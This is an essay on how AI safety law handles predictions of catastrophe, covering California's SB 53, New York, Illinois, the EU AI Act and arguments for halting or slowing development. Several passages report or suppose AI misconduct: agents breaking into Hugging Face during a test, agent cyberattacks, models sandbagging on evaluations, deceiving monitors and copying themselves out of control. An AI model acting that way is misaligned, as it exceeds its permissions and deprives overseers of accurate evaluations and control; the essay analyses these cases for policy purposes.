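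*A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026), from the research organisation RAND, estimates that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years. An earlier RAND strategy, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argues that governments must act before the first organism exists, because containment may be impossible afterwards. If they succeed, no country will have created mirror life, and nobody will be able to relax the ban slightly and observe the effects, as the NIH did with its rules on recombinant DNA. People in 2060 may know more about mirror proteins and immune cells, but they will probably still disagree about whether the ban prevented any harm.

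### How many alarms were false?

Critics of precaution often list scares that came to nothing. The European Environment Agency studied such lists because the first volume of its *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* had dealt almost entirely with warnings that governments ignored. The results appeared in the second volume as *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), a chapter by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner.

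Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, and judged that only four of them were. Irish Environment lists these as the swine flu campaign of 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease. About a third of the 88 cases showed evidence of a real risk, and another third were still unresolved, according to Dialogue Earth. In most of the others, Hansen and Tickner found problems with how people had defined the risk. They concluded that the fear of false alarms is misplaced and shouldn't prevent warranted precautions.

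That conclusion depends on Hansen and Tickner's criteria. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had taken preventive action and there was high confidence in the evidence that the risk was low. Cambridge Network objects that they judged the level of confidence themselves, and that their criteria excluded scares that never led to regulation, however much trouble those scares caused. It also suspects the agency of bias because of the agency's links with environmental groups. The objections to the criteria are fair, but the suspicion of bias doesn't show that any of the 88 cases is in the wrong category.

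The share of false alarms depends heavily on how the undecided cases are counted. Four out of all 88 cases is about 5%. Among the cases with a clear answer, there were four false alarms and about 30 real risks, so the share is about 12%. If every undecided case turned out to be harmless, about 33 of the 88 would be false alarms, or 38%. Scientists can reasonably require high confidence before calling an alarm false, but this standard leaves many precautions in the undecided group while they remain in force, because a ban that works also prevents people from learning what the product would have done.

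These percentages don't measure how often precautions turn out to be unnecessary, because Hansen and Tickner studied examples chosen by critics, not a representative sample of precautions. The critics may have chosen badly, or they may have overlooked hundreds of minor rules against harmless things because such rules are less interesting to write about. Few of the 88 cases involved a threat comparable to human extinction.

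The six cases from ozone to mirror life don't give us a reliable success rate either. People remember them because they were dramatic, well documented or recent, and their outcomes are hard to compare. Governments reduced the danger to the ozone layer, the swine flu danger of 1976 didn't appear, and British planners prepared at length for a different disease from the one that came. The share of successes among the six would therefore be no guide to the next warning. Calculating a meaningful rate would require a complete list of warnings, which Clarke and Eddy's study of Cassandras also lacked, and a way to judge warnings where the precaution is still in place.

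## How do current AI rules use predictions of catastrophe?

Most rules governments have adopted for frontier AI make developers explain how they would prevent a catastrophe, report dangerous incidents and, in some places, let outsiders check their work. These rules don't require anyone to believe a prediction of catastrophe. California's governor now wants the state to be able to shut a model down, and some researchers want all work on more powerful systems to stop. The stronger the measure, the more its value depends on how likely the catastrophe is and on whether the measure would prevent it.

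### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, the bill that Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to judge the probability of catastrophe. They could not have released a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill set no numerical threshold for unreasonable risk. If a developer had put the chance at one in a million and the attorney general had put it at 2%, they could have ended up in court, and the judge would also have struggled to decide which estimate was right.

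The California report that followed the veto recommended policies that are useful whichever side is right. Bommasani and colleagues wanted developers to publish more about their safety practices and pre-release testing. They also recommended protecting whistleblowers and outside researchers who test models, and collecting reports of harm after release. They accepted that any threshold for deciding which companies to cover would be imperfect, and advised governments to be ready to change what the threshold measures as well as its level.

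The legislature cited that work in SB 53, the transparency law that Newsom signed in September 2025. The law, as reproduced in the AI policy database AGORA (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and justify any material change within 30 days. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, by default every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

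The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
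- escaped the control of its developer or user

SB 53 sets no numerical threshold for a "material" risk, so it is as vague about probability as SB 1047 was. The vagueness matters less in SB 53 because a developer who misjudges the risk has usually published a poor assessment rather than violated a ban.

The threshold of 50 victims is closer to the scale of a plane crash than to the mass death that analysts of severe scenarios fear. This makes the law easier to defend, since someone who thinks human extinction from AI is absurd may still expect an AI-assisted cyberattack to cause $1 billion in damage. If disasters come, smaller ones are likely to come first, and reports about them could show whether predictions of larger ones deserve more belief.

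SB 53's main weakness is that developers write their own plans. The law lists ten subjects that a plan must address, including cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors, but sets no standard for any of them, so a company can write a plan that is easy to follow. The largest penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties. Only the attorney general can sue.

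An earlier version of California's AI safety law would have required outside auditors to check whether companies followed their own plans, but the final law dropped this requirement. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it would have started only in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that the law became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. One change made the law stronger by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe, which had been 100 victims.

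SB 53 also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, but only if somebody is hurt or killed. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk. Deception that a model uses to escape its developer's monitoring counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, in the best-known AI incident of the year. A lawyer could argue that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report it, because nobody is known to have been hurt and the agents were taking a hacking test at the time.

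In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) also want the government to receive enough information about serious incidents. Their lead writer, Scott Singer, was one of the two lead writers of the California report. They present SB 53 as a way to ease the evidence dilemma, because companies disclose how they manage risks, officials check the claims, and later laws can draw on the results. They add that California still needs more people who can evaluate models, and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California report, now works for Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on *Trust but Verify*, is now at OpenAI.

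### New York, Illinois, Europe and the White House

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. While it was still a bill, it had a stricter test for holding developers responsible. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. That wording suits a lawsuit over one injury better than a rule about extreme risks, because if a judge took "probable" to mean more likely than not, a developer could knowingly accept a 2% chance of killing a million people without being held responsible.

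Illinois's law, SB 315, adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to *United States*, a survey of the new rules by Tam, a lawyer. The audits check compliance, so an auditor can find that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, but a company with a poor plan could still pass.

Of these laws, only the European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, much as an economist would. It presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

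The Act also gives analysts of severe scenarios something like a formal hearing. A panel of independent scientists can alert the EU's AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level. The European Commission can then evaluate the model, but it needs firmer evidence before it can ask for safeguards, because the evaluation must raise a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market. The word "concrete" probably excludes a general argument that superintelligence would be dangerous, but a test in which a particular model helped a novice make a virus should qualify.

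President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on AI in September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so its value depends on what the companies would have done anyway.

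Each of these arrangements puts someone different in charge of deciding whether a predicted danger is credible:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Most demanding duty | Who judges the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in 2024 | Not releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | The developer, then perhaps a court |
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Publishing a safety plan and following it | The developer |
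| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much like SB 53, with faster incident reports | The developer |
| SB 315, Illinois | Audits begin in 2028 | Annual compliance audits | The developer, while an auditor checks compliance |
| AI Act, European Union | In force for these models | Assessing and reducing systemic risks | The developer, then the Commission |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Accepting an external auditor | The company |

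### What the duties have to achieve

The break-even method can show how much each kind of duty would have to reduce a risk to justify its cost. Nobody has reliable cost figures, so the ones below are invented. Each covers the whole industry for a year. At the value the American government places on a life, a million deaths would be a loss of $14.2 trillion, and the deaths of all Americans a loss of $4.8 quadrillion. Each entry is the smallest reduction in the year's probability of catastrophe that would justify the duty.

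| Duty and yearly cost | Accident costing $1 billion | A million deaths | Death of all Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish plans and report incidents, $50 million | 1 in 20 | 1 in 280,000 | 1 in 96 million |
| Outside audits, $200 million | 1 in 5 | 1 in 71,000 | 1 in 24 million |
| Delay new models by three months, $10 billion | not worth it | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 480,000 |
| Halt frontier training, $1 trillion | not worth it | 1 in 14 | 1 in 4,800 |

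A duty removes only part of a danger, so the danger must be larger than these figures for the duty to be worth its cost. If publishing plans prevented one in 100 disasters that would otherwise kill a million people, the chance of such a disaster would have to be at least one in 2,800 a year. Many people who reject the predictions of extinction would still accept an estimate that high. The table also leaves out the value of what officials may learn from published plans.

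The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, estimates a much higher cost of regulation. It says that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Federal taxes take roughly 17% of American output, so the estimate implies that state laws would cost the economy some $3.3 trillion.

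Even then, the laws would be worth keeping if they cut the chance of every American dying by 0.07 percentage points. That is about 2% of the AI experts' median estimate of extinction risk in the 2022 tournament, and 18% of the superforecasters'. But the association's figure depends on its own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers state AI laws in general, most of which don't address catastrophe, so it is weak evidence of what SB 53 costs.

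### When a test sets off the duty

An if-then duty requires extra protections once a model reaches a certain capability, so a government can prepare for a danger without predicting when it will come. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and that many such frameworks work this way. Several companies added safeguards to new models that year because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Triggering the duty on such doubt produces more false alarms than waiting for proof, but a false alarm leads only to some unnecessary safeguards.

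How well the duty works depends on how accurately a model's capabilities can be measured. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that developers' thresholds differ widely and that outsiders can't reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability, and that a test detects it 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model has the capability is about 5%. If the model often recognises the test and performs badly on purpose, so that detection falls to 40%, that chance is 13%.

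Computing thresholds such as 10²⁶ operations are cruder triggers, but a developer can check them before training starts. They are becoming less informative. SB 53 counts the computing power used for training and later modification, but not the computing power a model uses to answer questions, which Bengio and colleagues describe as an important source of recent progress. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definition.

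A rule's trigger can also come too late. The fullest public disclosures under SB 53 are due when a developer releases a model, but the agents in the Hugging Face attack caused damage during a test. The law's quarterly summaries cover internal use, but an accident could happen weeks before the next one is due.

California's newest proposals would put the state in charge of more of these triggers. In September 2026, after a series of incidents with AI agents, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up stronger rules. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Under the resulting recommendations, published in November, the state would set minimum standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. It could also cap recursive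 self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists further proposals. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, demonstrate that they can shut their models down, and disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The disclosure requirement is a good example of a duty that produces evidence, because outsiders can't easily see how far that automation has gone.

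Under a California proposal, officials could order an AI model shut down if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed.

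These limits answer many of the objections to a power that depends on somebody's prediction. But requiring compelling evidence of an imminent threat sets the same standard for every catastrophe, whatever its size. Suppose a shutdown costs $2 billion in lost business and disruption. It wouldn't be worth ordering to prevent an accident at SB 53's $1 billion threshold, even if the accident were certain, but it would be worth ordering to remove a one in 7,000 chance of a million deaths. Officials will probably never have compelling evidence of a danger that improbable. A law could let them act on weaker evidence when the threatened harm is larger, as American judges did with leaded petrol, but it would have to prevent them from justifying any order by speculating about enormous death tolls.

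An off switch also helps only if someone has noticed the problem and the model is still on computers the developer controls.

None of this is law yet. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom has drafted legislation and wants it passed before he leaves office. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act quickly in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Newsom's hurry in 2026 is consistent with his demand for empirical evidence in 2024, since the incidents gave him some of that evidence. But demanding such evidence has a drawback, because a state that waits for incidents may have to write its rules in a month.

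In the week of the recommendations, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. Courts can impose this kind of liability without predictions because they act only after the harm. The threat of damages can discourage accidents that a company could afford to pay for, but it does little to discourage a disaster that would cost many times what the company is worth.

### Planning what the government must be able to do

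According to Mengesha and colleagues, governments planning for emergencies usually rank dangers by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those at the top. They argue that this works badly when nobody can estimate the likelihood. They report that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or are assessed as less likely than one in 100,000 years.

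A danger just below the second limit could still justify a great deal of effort to prevent it. At the American price per life, the lives of the United Kingdom's 69 million people are valued at about $980 trillion, so a one in 100,000 yearly chance of losing all of them is an expected loss of nearly $10 billion a year. The superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 works out at about one in 20,000 a year, which is above the limit. The two-year horizon is the more serious obstacle, because many analysts who predict a catastrophe expect it later.

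Capability-based planning starts with what a government would need to do. For example, officials might ask who would notice if an unreleased model copied itself to rented computers, which agency would be responsible, and whether that agency could legally order the cloud company to switch the machines off. They can answer these questions without agreeing on whether the chance of such an escape is 10% or 0.01%.

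Mengesha and colleagues propose a three-step method that starts with collecting varied scenarios in four classes: loss of control, biological attacks, cyberattacks and the concentration of power. Within each class, planners look for a scenario for each of the eight combinations of three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm. This is meant to keep them from planning for only one kind of disaster. American planners once built a list of national capabilities from 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism.

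Next, raters judge each government capability against each scenario. A capability pairs an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model. The raters ask whether it applies, whether officials could use it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also score its effectiveness and side effects from one to three. Finally, planners choose a decision rule. They might favour capabilities that help in many scenarios with little harm, only those that could stop a disaster outright, or those that are irreplaceable in the worst cases.

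In a small pilot, the capabilities of mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under nearly every rule for ranking them. If that result holds, a government could start on both before deciding how much risk to accept. But when the rule counted only capabilities that could stop a disaster, mobilising institutions dropped to almost nothing and containing a deployed model came first. Biological scenarios required few capabilities, while loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13, so one missing capability could ruin the whole response.

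These results are only illustrative. The research team rated 13 of the 65 capabilities itself, each at most twice, and says it isn't strongly committed to the rankings. The method also depends on probability more than it seems to, because ranking capabilities by the share of scenarios in which they help gives every scenario the same weight. With eight scenarios in each of the four classes, a capability that helps in every biological scenario and no others scores 25%. If each biological scenario were ten times as likely as any non-biological one, the score should be about 77%. The method works best for finding capabilities that would be useful under almost any weights, or for discovering that no agency has the legal power to take an obvious step.

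It also can't help much with a catastrophe that leaves no time to respond. People who expect such a catastrophe want governments to prevent the dangerous system from existing.

### The case for stopping

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the best-known case for predicting an AI catastrophe in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI system's behaviour scores well, rather than writing its aims into it, and nobody can yet read from those numbers what the system would pursue in new circumstances. They argue that a system far more capable than people, with aims even somewhat different from human ones, would have reasons to take the resources people live on and would be able to take them.

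Their most important point is that engineers normally make things safe by studying failures, but nobody would survive the first failure of a superintelligent system to study it. Tests on weaker systems may not help, because a system that can't overpower people has reasons to behave well that disappear once it can. If this is right, duties to produce evidence can't yield the evidence that matters most, and an if-then trigger can give false assurance until the disaster.

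Yudkowsky and Soares expect disaster if anyone builds more powerful AI with current methods, so they want an international treaty that stops its development everywhere. They suggest international monitoring for anyone who owns more than a set number of chips, a limit that could be as low as eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. Because they consider disaster the expected result, their argument doesn't rely on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss. Someone who shared their estimate would accept almost any sacrifice to halt development.

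One can take a halt seriously without sharing their certainty. If stopping frontier training for a year cost $1 trillion, it would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 0.02 percentage points to be worthwhile. That is only 5% or 6% of the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%. But a one-year halt might not achieve even this, because it would mostly postpone the danger unless people used the time to learn how to control such systems.

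Their argument is weakest where it assumes a sharp break between systems that people can correct and systems they can't. If capabilities grow gradually, as they have so far, some failures will come early enough to learn from. The incidents of 2026 may be such failures.

A public statement in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely, which would place the burden of proof on developers. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), he proposed outside evaluators who work inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first,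 and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. The other two are harder because they need rivals to agree. A leading company might also benefit from a slowdown that preserved its lead, which is a reason to prefer limits that outsiders set and check.

### The case that stopping would make things worse

Narayanan and Kapoor took a different view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published a few months before Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to reorganise their work around a new tool. Even if laboratory progress is fast, hospitals and power stations can be slow to adopt AI, which gives people time to correct many mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability from its power, arguing that a capable system can do little harm if people limit its access, monitor it and keep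 important decisions for themselves.

The strongest argument from critics of AI restrictions is that restrictions could increase the danger. To keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands, a government would probably confine it to a few licensed companies. Those companies would be attractive targets for theft and political capture. A flaw in one model would affect everyone who used it, and fewer independent researchers would be able to find it. Restrictions would also become harder to enforce as training became cheaper. If they eventually failed, society would have little practice defending itself against the technology.

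They recommend resilience instead, meaning the ability to limit harm and recover from it, whatever its source. Governments would strengthen computer security and public health, help defenders use AI, and keep many groups working on AI. For instance, better screening of synthetic DNA orders would help guard against terrorists whether or not they had used AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that resilience protects people only from disasters they survive, and that better hospitals won't stop a superintelligent system. This is true, but it helps their case only if such a system is likely enough. Suppose the future will be either sudden, with a 50% chance of catastrophe, or gradual, with a 1% chance. A halt would reduce the risk in a sudden future to 30% but, by concentrating the technology, raise the risk in a gradual one to 2%. Resilience would not change the risk in a sudden future but would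 reduce it to 0.5% in a gradual one. Ignoring other costs, the halt is better if the chance of a sudden future is above about 7%.

These numbers are invented, and the answer depends heavily on how much a halt would lower the risk. If a halt would lower the risk in a sudden future only from 50% to 48%, perhaps because some countries would cheat, the chance of that future would have to be above 43%. Much of the disagreement is about whether a halt would work, although people argue mostly about how probable a catastrophe is.

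### Washington's objections

The Trump administration opposes restraint for other reasons. It argues that American companies need freedom to innovate to keep the country's lead, and that fifty sets of state rules would burden companies, especially small ones. In December 2025 the president signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

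The administration has raised these objections even to modest rules. A Republican bill in Utah would have made large developers publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. The White House told a state senator that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a committee without dissent but died in the Utah Senate.

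The worry about losing a lead is some reason to oppose a halt in one country, because a less careful rival could build the dangerous system first. It is a much weaker reason to oppose a duty to publish a safety plan, which hardly slows anyone down. The objection to conflicting state rules is better, but it supports a good federal law, which Congress hasn't passed. The main proposal, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, originally would have blocked new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November one of its two sponsors released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand.

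*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote. These results make a federal AI law more likely, but public concern isn't evidence about the size of the risk.

### What both camps accept

People who disagree sharply about catastrophe have agreed on several policies. In late 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Daniel Kokotajlo and other writers of the *AI 2027* scenario. They agreed that transparency, auditing and incident reporting are beneficial, that governments need the expertise to follow what AI companies are doing, and that AI systems shouldn't control critical infrastructure for now. They also agreed that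 a secret, very rapid acceleration of AI research would be bad and that governments should watch for it. That agreement supports California's proposal to make companies disclose how much computing power they use to automate research, but it doesn't settle whether the state should be able to cap such work.

The agreement extends to some opponents of heavy regulation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that an industry representative, a Republican legislator and a privacy advocate at a December debate all thought AI needed more oversight, but disagreed about whether Congress or the states should provide it. Yudkowsky and Soares would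 regard all these measures as far too little, though more information about what companies are building would also help enforce the treaty they want.

Outside audits may be the hardest of the shared measures to do well. Companies usually choose and pay their auditors. A METR employee told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that the companies will keep working with them. Under the November recommendations, the state would license auditors and revoke the licences of those who lose their independence. Officials would also consider assigning auditors to companies, so that a company couldn't pick the auditor least likely to find a problem.
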